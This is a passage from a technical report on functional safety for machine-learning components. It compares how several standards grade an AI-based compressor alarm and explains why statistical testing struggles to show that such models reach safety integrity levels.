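The ISO/IEC table has the same entry for Class II from A1 to C, an "appropriate set of requirements". Developers have to assemble that set from existing standards and from the report's chapters on risks, testing and safeguards. The table therefore helps them find out whether an accepted method exists, but not how much work it involves. It also leaves out severity, so an alarm that prevents scratches can share a cell with one that prevents explosions, and engineers have to set the SIL separately.

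One component can contain technology of several classes. The C++ libraries that run a neural network are in Class I because engineers can review them as ordinary software, but the trained model is more likely to be in Class II or III. A model's class can also change while the model stays the same, because Class III depends on what methods are known at the time. Assigning a model to Class II may be contentious. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a critique of the report's account of AI subsystems, Ladkin (2024) calls it an open question how engineers can verify and validate machine learning in safety-critical applications.

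The compressor alarm is at usage level A2 because it is part of the safety function but the operator makes the decision. The vibration of rotating parts follows known physics, so Class II is a reasonable assumption.

The boundary between levels C and D can decide whether a design is acceptable. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes an AI system for operators who load compressed hydrogen onto ships. The system estimates a leak's rate from early sensor readings, with an average error of 0.052 grams per second in tests, and forecasts how the gas will spread. Operators can then act before the gas reaches a flammable concentration, which automatically triggers an independent emergency shutdown. The paper places the system at level D because conventional logic controls the shutdown. Level D allows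 technology of any class, including models that keep learning in operation.

Level C seems to fit the hydrogen forecasts better. ISO/IEC's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, and the forecasts are meant to help operators avoid emergency shutdowns. An overly optimistic forecast could lead operators to wait, so that the shutdown system has to act more often. The choice of level matters most for Class III technology, for which there is no known method at level C.

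### The successor to TR 5469

ISO and the IEC are developing a technical specification, TS 22440, with requirements as well as guidance. It began as a single document, but on 6 May 2024 ISO/IEC deleted that project and registered Part 1, on requirements, and Part 2, on guidance. Part 3 contains examples. The comment period for its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC, and in October Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as a committee draft.

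TS 22440 has a slightly wider scope than TR 5469, which covers the use of AI to design and develop safety functions. TS 22440 also covers the use of AI to verify them, and how security threats can affect safety. BSI reports that specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing the series together. According to ELISA (2026), a project on the use of Linux in safety applications, the draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, which could help developers at usage levels B1 and B2. The technology classes will probably remain, since the draft third edition of IEC 61508 depends on them.

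### SIL and task complexity

*Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Diemert, Millet and colleagues, 2023) combines the SIL that engineers have allocated to a component with the complexity of its task to give an AI-SIL, which developers use to choose development and verification methods. Complexity depends on how varied and unpredictable the inputs are (input entropy) and how far the task leaves the right output open (output non-determinism).

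Information theory measures entropy in bits. Eight vibration sensors that each independently report one of 16 equally likely levels have a combined entropy of 8 × log₂16 = 32 bits. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels could have up to about 1.2 million bits. Real photographs have far fewer because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, but they still vary much more than the sensor readings. Outputs differ too, since an alarm is either right or wrong to sound, while a self-driving car often has several acceptable ways around an obstacle.

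The argument for including complexity is that a SIL reflects how much depends on a component, not how hard the component is to get right. A component that reads a dial and one that looks for people in a crowded yard can both be SIL 1, even though the second is much harder to get right. However, entropy is an imperfect guide to difficulty. Photographs of a warning lamp can vary in millions of ways, but a simple program can usually tell whether the lamp is lit.

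The compressor alarm has SIL 1 and a fairly simple task. The example does not describe the data in enough detail to rate their complexity, so the comparison below gives the inputs to the AI-SIL instead of a final level. Many plant components have no SIL, so this method lacks its usual starting point for them.

### Severity and software control in the US military

The US Department of Defense's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, combines the severity of an accident with the software's control over the hazard to give a software criticality index, where 1 is the strictest. Engineers first identify a hazard and assess its risk, then choose a control category for the software, according to a presentation published by the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA). They then look up the index in a matrix, which another NDIA presentation reproduces.

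| Control category | Role of the software | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, and nothing can intervene in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Leaves time for independent protection to intervene, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands or critical information, with redundant independent protection | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
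| 4. Influential | Informs an operator who need not act to prevent an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no effect on safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Catastrophic harm includes death, and critical harm includes permanent partial disability. Marginal harm includes an injury that causes at least one lost working day. Financial losses are also graded, with thresholds of $10 million for catastrophic, $1 million for critical and $100,000 for marginal.

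The index determines the level of rigour, which NDIA defines as the depth and breadth of software analysis and verification. At index 1, engineers analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and test the software in depth for safety. They can omit the code analysis at index 2, and both the code and design analyses at index 3. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no safety work.

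Moving from index 2 to index 1 adds less assurance for a machine-learning component than for an ordinary program, because code analysis reveals little about a trained model.

If engineers do not complete the tasks, they must assign a level to the resulting risk. Unfinished work counts as a high risk at index 1 and a serious risk at index 2, and the programme's managers must decide what to do about the risk. The consequences of skipped work are therefore more visible than in the plant guideline, where a component with an unexplained gap does not meet its level.

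The compressor alarm belongs in category 2 because the operator must act on it to prevent the accident. Losing an arm is critical harm, so the index is 2. By contrast, the plant guideline's table gives its largest reduction to components that only supply information, such as displays, whether or not anything else would prevent the accident.

### Severity, exposure and controllability in cars

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, combines ratings of severity, exposure and controllability into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. Severity ranges from S1, for light or moderate injuries, to S3, for injuries that people may not survive. Exposure is how often the vehicle is in a situation where a malfunction could cause harm, rated E1 for very rare situations, E2 for less than 1% of operating time, E3 for 1% to 10%, and E4 for more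 than 10%. Controllability is C1 if at least 99% of drivers or other people involved could avoid the harm, C2 if at least 90% could, and C3 if fewer could.

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) reproduces the full table. A dash means that ordinary quality management is enough.

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | – | – | – |
| S1 | E2 | – | – | – |
| S1 | E3 | – | – | A |
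| S1 | E4 | – | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | – | – | – |
| S2 | E2 | – | – | A |
| S2 | E3 | – | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | – | – | A |
| S3 | E2 | – | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

The table is equivalent to adding the three class numbers. A total of 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. One step in exposure or controllability corresponds very roughly to a factor of ten in probability, so adding steps is like multiplying probabilities. Addition therefore makes more sense here than it would for the Japanese grades, although the steps between severity classes are harder to justify in this way.

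Engineers can change the ratings through design. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* gives two examples. Letting a human intervene may improve controllability, and restricting self-driving cars to sunny, dry places reduces exposure. Engineers can also divide an ASIL D requirement between two independent ASIL B components, or an ASIL C requirement between an ASIL A and an ASIL B component.

The standard does not apply to compressors, but the method works as a comparison. A lost arm is a severe injury that the worker would probably survive, so severity is S2. A missed alarm matters only if a part is failing while the worker is nearby, which happens less than once a year, so exposure is E1. The worker cannot dodge the fragments, and an operator who gets no alarm has no reason to act, so controllability is C3. The total is 6, and ASIL A starts at 7.

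ISO has also published ISO/PAS 8800 for AI in road vehicles. According to BSI's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, it covers vehicle-level risks from AI errors, including insufficient outputs, systematic errors and hardware errors. ISO (2024) includes a section on applying ISO 26262 to AI systems, so developers still work with ASILs.

Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers build an assurance argument for each project, with claims about the AI's safety and evidence for each claim. The specification has no table that turns an ASIL into fixed requirements for a model. Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025), in *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*, quote its explanation that detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk are not possible. Three of the four people who proposed the AI-SIL helped write this presentation, which recommends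 ISO/PAS 8800 to other industries as an interim solution. An argument can fit a project more closely than a table, but two teams with similar components may find it harder to compare their work.

### Autonomy levels in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also classifies AI by its relationship to people. At Level 1 the AI assists a person, and at Level 2 it cooperates with one. An alarm that leaves the decision to a pilot would be at Level 1. EASA explores the more autonomous Level 3 in the latest issue of its concept paper. Under EASA's guidance, the required work can vary with both the AI level and how critical the component is. These arrangements are not settled. In September, EASA (2026) still described the latest issue as proposed, and ELISA listed the related industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, as due at the end of 2026. Pai (2023) reports in *Machine learning failure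 modes and failure rates* that whether machine-learning models have failure rates at all was already controversial in the discussions around that standard.

### One alarm model under five schemes

The table below shows the schemes applied to the compressor alarm and to variations of that case. The added trip is an independent, conventional device that stops the compressor before anything breaks. The owner installed the alarm to protect the worker, so with the trip in place, the team may leave lost production out of the safety grade.

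| Case | Plant guideline | TR 5469 | AI-SIL inputs | US military index | ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm as described | Lv 3 | A2, Class II: additional requirements | SIL 1, fairly simple task | 2 | No ASIL |
| The injury would probably be fatal | Lv 3 | Same | Same | 1 | ASIL A |
| The model stops the compressor itself | Lv 3 | A1, Class II: additional requirements | Same | 1 | No ASIL |
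| The model uses video instead of vibration data | Lv 3 | A2, possibly Class III: no known method | SIL 1, more complex task | 2 | No ASIL |
| A trip also protects the worker | Lv 1 | C, Class II: additional requirements | No SIL | 4 | No ASIL |
| With the trip, and a binding limit on false alarms | Lv 2 | C, Class II: additional requirements | No SIL | 4 | No ASIL |

Readers can compare which changes affect each scheme's result. The labels are on different scales, so index 2 does not mean the same amount of work as Lv 2.

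The result for ISO 26262 is low mainly because the compressor rarely fails. The standard's lowest exposure class covers a wide range of rare events, so a compressor that failed every 2 years would still have no ASIL. In a SIL assessment, the same change gives SIL 2. Both methods use frequency, but engineers calibrate a SIL to the risk that is tolerable at a particular plant, whereas ISO 26262 has fixed classes designed for cars.

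A fatal injury would give an ASIL because ISO 26262 bases severity on the threat to life. It would also make the military requirements stricter, moving the index from 2 to 1, but it wouldn't change the plant result. The plant guideline puts disabling injuries and deaths in the same row, and the invented risk limit in the previous section was the same for both.

Removing the operator's decision makes the military requirements stricter but does not affect the plant level, because row I does not lower the level for human involvement. ISO/IEC's usage level changes from A2 to A1, but its table gives the same result for both.

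Switching to video does not change the grade under the plant guideline, the military index or ISO 26262, because these schemes grade what depends on the model, not the type of model. But it still changes the developers' work. For example, Lv 3 requires a formal guarantee of stability, which is much harder to provide for video than for a few vibration readings.

The trip makes both the plant and the military requirements less strict, because whether an accident happens no longer depends on the alarm. A binding limit on false alarms then raises the plant level again, from Lv 1 to Lv 2. The limit has no effect under the other schemes, because it doesn't change the danger, the technology or the task.

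### What the second axis measures

| Scheme | What it adds to severity or SIL | What it leaves ungraded |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese guidelines | Average performance, with human control already part of the safety grade | How often a hazard arises, unless a SIL assessment considers it; technical opacity; task difficulty |
| TR 5469 | Technical opacity and the AI's role in the safety function | Severity, frequency and average performance |
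| AI-SIL | Task difficulty | Average performance, and harm too slight for a SIL |
| US military standard | Software control, including whether people can intervene | Frequency in the software index, technical opacity and average performance |
| ISO 26262 | Human control and exposure | Property damage, technical opacity and average performance |

Technical opacity and task difficulty are different risks, though they often go together. A neural network that reads a dial is opaque but has an easy task, and ISO/IEC's technology class would tend to count against it. Steering a forklift through a crowded yard is a hard task even for a program of explicit rules, which is easier to inspect. If a machine-learning component did the steering instead, complexity in the AI-SIL would count against it.

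The three schemes that grade human control also measure it differently. ISO 26262 has the clearest test, because it uses the share of people who could avoid the harm. The US military standard distinguishes between an operator who must act and one who only receives information. The plant guideline uses a person's place in the decision process, which is easier to determine but is a weaker indication of whether that person would prevent an accident.

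Only the Japanese scheme grades average performance, so the other schemes have no grade that would show in advance that false alarms might weaken the operator's check. Even the Japanese performance grade shows this only partly, because it depends mainly on how binding the target is.

For plant owners, the most useful addition from the other schemes would be ISO/IEC's technology class, which a team could check before setting the grades. If the safety function depends on a Class III model, the team would know early that there is not yet an accepted way to develop the model to be safe enough. Under the plant guideline alone, the team might discover this only when it tried to meet the Lv 3 requirement for a formal guarantee.

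## Whether testing can show that a level has been reached

The combined level determines how carefully developers build a component. Finding out how often the component fails requires testing, and a short calculation shows how much.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a component fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent. The probability that it completes *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below *p*, a team needs a test that a component failing that often would pass at most 5% of the time:

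(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small:

*n* ≈ 3/*p*

For 99% confidence the figure is 4.6/*p*. The same rule works for equipment in continuous use, with hours in place of trials. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) applies it to the upper limit of each SIL band. The last column below adds the time 100 installations would need to collect those hours.

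| SIL | Failure-free demands | Failure-free hours | Time with 100 installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 300,000 | 4 months |
| 2 | 300 | 3 million | 3.4 years |
| 3 | 3,000 | 30 million | 34 years |
| 4 | 30,000 | 300 million | 340 years |

Each of the thirty demands has to be a case where the safety function is needed, so photographs of sound pipes cannot be used to measure how often a component misses corroded ones. In the compressor example, the model's failure probability could be at most 0.017 after allowing for the hardware, so the model would have to catch about 175 impending break-ups in a row to show that it met this limit. With one break-up every 20 years, a single compressor would have to run for 3,500 years to provide that many.

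A component also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. One that misses 2% of dangerous cases is well within the SIL 1 limit of 10%, yet it would fail a 30-case test 45% of the time. A team can allow for this by planning a longer test, with 46 trials if it accepts one failure or 61 if it accepts two.

### How the assumptions fail for machine learning

The rule assumes independent trials. If a team tests a model on ten photographs of each of three corroded pipes, the 30 photographs may amount to fewer than 30 independent trials. In the extreme case, where the model is either right about every photograph of a pipe or wrong about every one, there are only three trials. Thirty correct answers would then be compatible with a miss rate as high as 63%.

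Trials can also depend on one another when the software retains information from earlier ones. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, explains that the rule suits protection software that returns to the same starting state after each demand. A model that processes one photograph at a time can meet this condition, but one that keeps learning in operation cannot, because each input may change how it processes the next.

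The test cases must also occur in the same proportions as in operation. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two distributions be identical. They give the example of software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. If that combination never occurred in the operating records but sometimes occurs in a new application, the software will fail there even though it has no recorded failures.

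Machine learning is especially sensitive to differences between test and operating conditions. Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, warns that a model's errors can be arbitrarily large if operation concentrates on situations that the training data covered poorly. Suppose a model misses 1% of corroded pipes when they are dry and 50% when they are wet. If 5% of the corroded pipes in the test are wet, the overall miss rate is about 3.5%. In a rainy month when 40% are wet, the same model misses 20.6%, which is outside the SIL 1 limit.

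Developers often deliberately make test sets unrepresentative of ordinary operation by adding rare dangerous cases, darkening photographs and searching for inputs the model gets wrong. These tests are good for finding faults, but a model's failure rate on them is not an estimate of its failure rate in the plant. To estimate that rate as well, a team needs a separate set of test cases drawn from ordinary operation, or has to reweight its results by how often each kind of case occurs there.

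The model must also stay the same. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, point out that engineers cannot trace the effects of retraining in detail, so they have to validate the whole system again. For a component in continuous use, this resets the count of failure-free hours. A company that retrains its model every year would need at least 35 installations to collect 300,000 hours on each version.

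Retraining is less of a problem for a component that acts on demand, because developers can replay recorded cases on the new version. The cases remain a fair test only if developers have not trained on them or repeatedly used them to choose between versions.

Finally, the failure count is accurate only if somebody notices every failure. If a component labels a corroded pipe "do not inspect" and nobody inspects it, the miss is recorded as a success. A plant can correct for this by inspecting a random sample of the pipes the component passed, but that uses some of the labour the component was meant to save.

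### Grading a model like a safety sensor

Morikawa and Matsubara proposed treating a machine-learning component like a sensor that protects people. Sensors also give readings that vary with their surroundings, and IEC TS 62998-1 already has performance classes for them, from A to F. The condition is:

*P* > 1 − *L*/*D*

*P* is the probability that an output falls within the safe range, *L* is the permitted number of dangerous failures per hour, and *D* is the number of outputs the system requests per hour. Multiplying the requests per hour by the share that go wrong gives *D*(1 − *P*), which must stay below *L*, and the formula follows from this. For SIL 3, *L* is 10⁻⁷. With four requests an hour, at most 2.5 outputs in 100 million may be unsafe, which is the limit for class E.

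AIST matches safety grades to sensor classes. This makes it possible to attach numbers to the grades, though AIST does not do so. The figures in the last column come from the zero-failure rule.

| AIST safety grade | Sensor class | Permitted share of unsafe outputs | Failure-free trials for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A | 2.4 × 10⁻³ | 1,250 |
| 0.2 | B | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| 1 | C | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 million |
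| 2 | D | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 12 million |

A plant could hardly run a million independent trials for a grade 1 component. Morikawa and Matsubara avoid the need for these trials by measuring the spread of the outputs and assuming, in their example, that it follows a normal distribution. Suppose a model predicts pipe thickness without bias, and an overestimate of more than 1 mm is dangerous. Class C then requires a standard deviation of at most 0.22 mm, which a team could check with a few hundred measurements. Class E permits only 1/120 as many unsafe outputs, but the standard deviation only has to fall to 0.18 mm.

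A few hundred measurements show how the model usually errs, but they are too few to support the safety claim, which concerns errors more than four standard deviations from the mean. The team will almost certainly never have seen errors that large. If glare or a faulty input causes a gross error once in 10,000 readings, the component does not even reach class B, however narrow the usual spread of its errors.

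Morikawa and Matsubara rate the method among the cheapest of the five they compare, but they acknowledge that there is little experience with it and that the sensor specification is not widely used. The method seems most suitable for a model whose errors have a known physical cause. A yes-or-no judgment about a photograph has no measurable distance from the right answer, so a team would have to return to counting errors.

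### Adding up the risk over small regions

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, estimate the probability that a classifier gets its next input wrong. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and combine two estimates for each cell *i*: the probability Opᵢ that an input in operation falls there, and the probability λᵢ that the model misclassifies an input from that cell. The overall probability is:

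λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

In a hypothetical example, three cells receive 70%, 25% and 5% of the inputs and have error rates of 0.1%, 1% and 20%. The total error rate is 0.07% + 0.25% + 1% = 1.32%. The rarest cell contributes most of the risk, but an engineer could not tell this from the total alone.

Dong and colleagues find a cell's error rate by slightly altering an input many times and counting the wrong answers. They assume that all the inputs in a small enough cell have the same correct label, which lets them generate many test cases from one labelled example. In cells without labelled data, they treat the model's most common prediction as correct. If the model is consistently wrong in such a cell, the method counts it as right.

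This may be one reason for a result on a two-dimensional problem from Siemens Mobility, apparently the challenge that Braband and Schäbe described. The method estimated the probability of error at 0.49%, but the model got 1.8% of ordinary test points wrong.

Images have far too many cells to examine them all, so Dong and colleagues compress each picture into a few numbers, use those numbers to estimate how common the picture is, and test a random sample of regions. They tried this on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Some of the models had been trained on pictures altered to fool them, a method called adversarial training.

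| Model | Error on ordinary test data | Estimated probability of misclassification |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, normal training | 2.4% | 0.05% |
| Digits, adversarial training | 2.1% | 0.02% |
| Photographs, normal training | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| Photographs, adversarial training | 16.3% | 9.7% |

For the photographs, adversarial training almost doubled the error on ordinary pictures but cut the estimated probability of misclassification by more than two thirds, because the estimate also covers altered pictures. Which model is better depends on how often such alterations occur in use. Dong and colleagues assume that all inputs within a small region are equally likely, which may not be true of real dirt or glare. Comparing these estimates directly with a SIL limit would therefore be risky.

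The main case study is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment and then docks by itself. Its model recognises six objects, including a pipe, a gas tank and the docking cage. A hazard analysis showed how a misclassification could lead to erratic navigation or a collision, and a fault tree connected these events to the failure of individual parts. The team then compressed each camera image from 196,608 values to eight and applied the method.

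Adversarial training again reduced the estimated probability of misclassification, but average precision, a common score for object detection, fell from 0.92 to 0.85 on the test data and from 0.91 to 0.71 for the docking cage. For a vehicle that has to dock safely, the drop for the docking cage could matter more than the reduction in misclassification.

The study also did not show that the vehicle was safe enough. Dong and colleagues wanted to base the safety target on the record of human divers and remote operators, but they expected a lack of data on how often people fail at this work. They covered only classification, not whether the model locates an object correctly, detects it in time and keeps track of it.

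### Checking between the training examples

A method that Dietterich proposed in 2025 does not depend on how often each situation occurs. It measures how far a model strays from a straight line between two neighbouring training examples, *x*₁ and *x*₂. If *f* is the model, the team looks for the largest difference between

*f*(*αx*₁ + (1 − *α*)*x*₂) and *αf*(*x*₁) + (1 − *α*)*f*(*x*₂)

as *α* goes from 0 to 1. Suppose a model predicts a wall thickness of 6.0 mm for one flow rate and 5.6 mm for the next one in the data. Halfway between them, the straight line gives 5.8 mm. If the model gives 7.1 mm, it may be dangerously wrong at a flow rate that no test included.

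This would suit a plant model with a few physical inputs, since it can reveal bad behaviour in gaps shared by the training and test data. It is less useful for photographs, because a blend of two pictures is rarely one that a camera would take. Dietterich notes that the calculation may not scale up, and that no single validation method is enough to ensure safety. The result is also an error size, in millimetres here, so it cannot show that a component meets a failure rate.

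### The case against relying on tests

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that testing alone cannot justify very high confidence in any system. Critical aircraft functions may fail no more than about once in a billion hours. Testing for a billion hours would take about 115,000 years with one copy of the system, or over a century with 1,000 copies, and the zero-failure rule requires three billion hours.

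Aircraft still pass certification because engineers understand how the systems work. They analyse the hazards and check the design against the requirements and the software against the design, which gives them confidence that few or no faults remain. Testing adds to this confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a method called conservative Bayesian inference for combining this prior confidence with test results. If engineers are already 95% confident that a system has no faults, *n* hours without failure can support a prediction of about 10*n* more. Without that prior confidence, the chance of getting through another *n* hours without failure is only about 50%.

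The chance of surviving those 10*n* hours depends mostly on how confident engineers already were that the system has no faults. In the worst case, a system they think is 95% likely to be free of faults has a 96% chance. If they think it is only 50% likely, the chance can be as low as 60%. For a trained model, the prior confidence may be close to zero, because developers cannot inspect the model as they would a program, and if it has already misread some test pictures, they know that it has faults. The method then adds nothing to the test results.

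Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore put as little trust as possible in the model. They recommend surrounding it with simpler systems that check its behaviour during operation, the last of which are conventionally engineered guards. For example, a conventional navigation system can keep an AI-controlled aircraft inside a permitted area by overriding the AI at the boundary. The safety argument then rests mainly on the guard, which engineers can analyse.

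A guard needs its own reliable information, however. If a car's guard uses machine learning to detect pedestrians, it may have the same weakness as the system it checks. This is often less of a problem in industrial plants, where conventional sensors can measure pressure or vibration. But a guard that has only the photograph of a pipe cannot independently check whether the pipe is corroded.

### Why low levels are easier

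The billion-hour argument hardly applies to a component that needs at most SIL 1, the highest level the plant guideline allows. Ladkin and Littlewood see significant obstacles to relying on statistical testing alone at SIL 2, 3 and 4, but do not extend that warning to SIL 1. A plant with good records of past demands may be able to collect 30 or even 175 independent cases.

The number of cases is only part of the difficulty. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that even for a failure probability of one in a thousand, a valid test has to reproduce the real environment, sample it in the right proportions and judge every result correctly. A 30-case test must meet the same conditions, although a plant can check 30 cases far more carefully than 3,000. In 2024, Ladkin still described statistically evaluating opaque machine-learning software as possible in theory but controversial for safety-related use.

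Monitors further reduce the testing needed. If somebody is always near the compressor, a model that provided the whole risk reduction of 500 would need about 1,500 successful trials, even if the hardware never failed. With the independent vibration trip, the model has to contribute only a factor of 5. That permits a failure probability of 0.2, which 14 successful trials would support.

The saving is real only if the model does not tend to miss the same break-ups as the trip. Ideally, the trip would have missed all 14 cases, but such cases are the hardest to find. Morikawa and Matsubara, like Braband and Schäbe, would also let a monitor take over the full SIL, so that the model needs no failure rate.

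### What a team at Lv 2 may not know

A team can satisfy every Lv 2 requirement without knowing how often its component makes a dangerous misjudgment. Lv 2 requires developers to set their pass criteria before validation, but the criterion can be overall accuracy, which can hide a high miss rate.

A limit on misses helps only if the test includes enough dangerous cases. If a test set contained 20 corroded pipes and the component detected them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, which is above the SIL 1 limit. Reaching Lv 3 would not show that the component meets that limit either, because the extra tests and guarantees at Lv 3 do not include a maximum miss rate.

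IEC 61508 leaves a similar gap for ordinary software because it sets failure targets only for whole safety functions. Ladkin and Littlewood argue that part of a function's target still applies to its software and that developers should routinely show that the software meets it, but they know of very few cases where anyone has. The gap is more serious for machine learning because careful development is weaker evidence that a trained model has few faults.

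The Liaison Council permits a numerical target but does not require one, so a plant owner who wants to know the miss rate has to ask for it. At safety grade 0.2 or above, developers already have to plan how much data to collect for each dangerous case, and they can use the zero-failure rule to set the amount. If the owner can tolerate a miss rate of 5%, the plan should include at least 59 independent dangerous cases reserved for testing, and the component has to catch all of them. If the plant has too few recorded faults for that test, the owner would do better to make sure conventional equipment keeps the plant safe when the component misses a fault.
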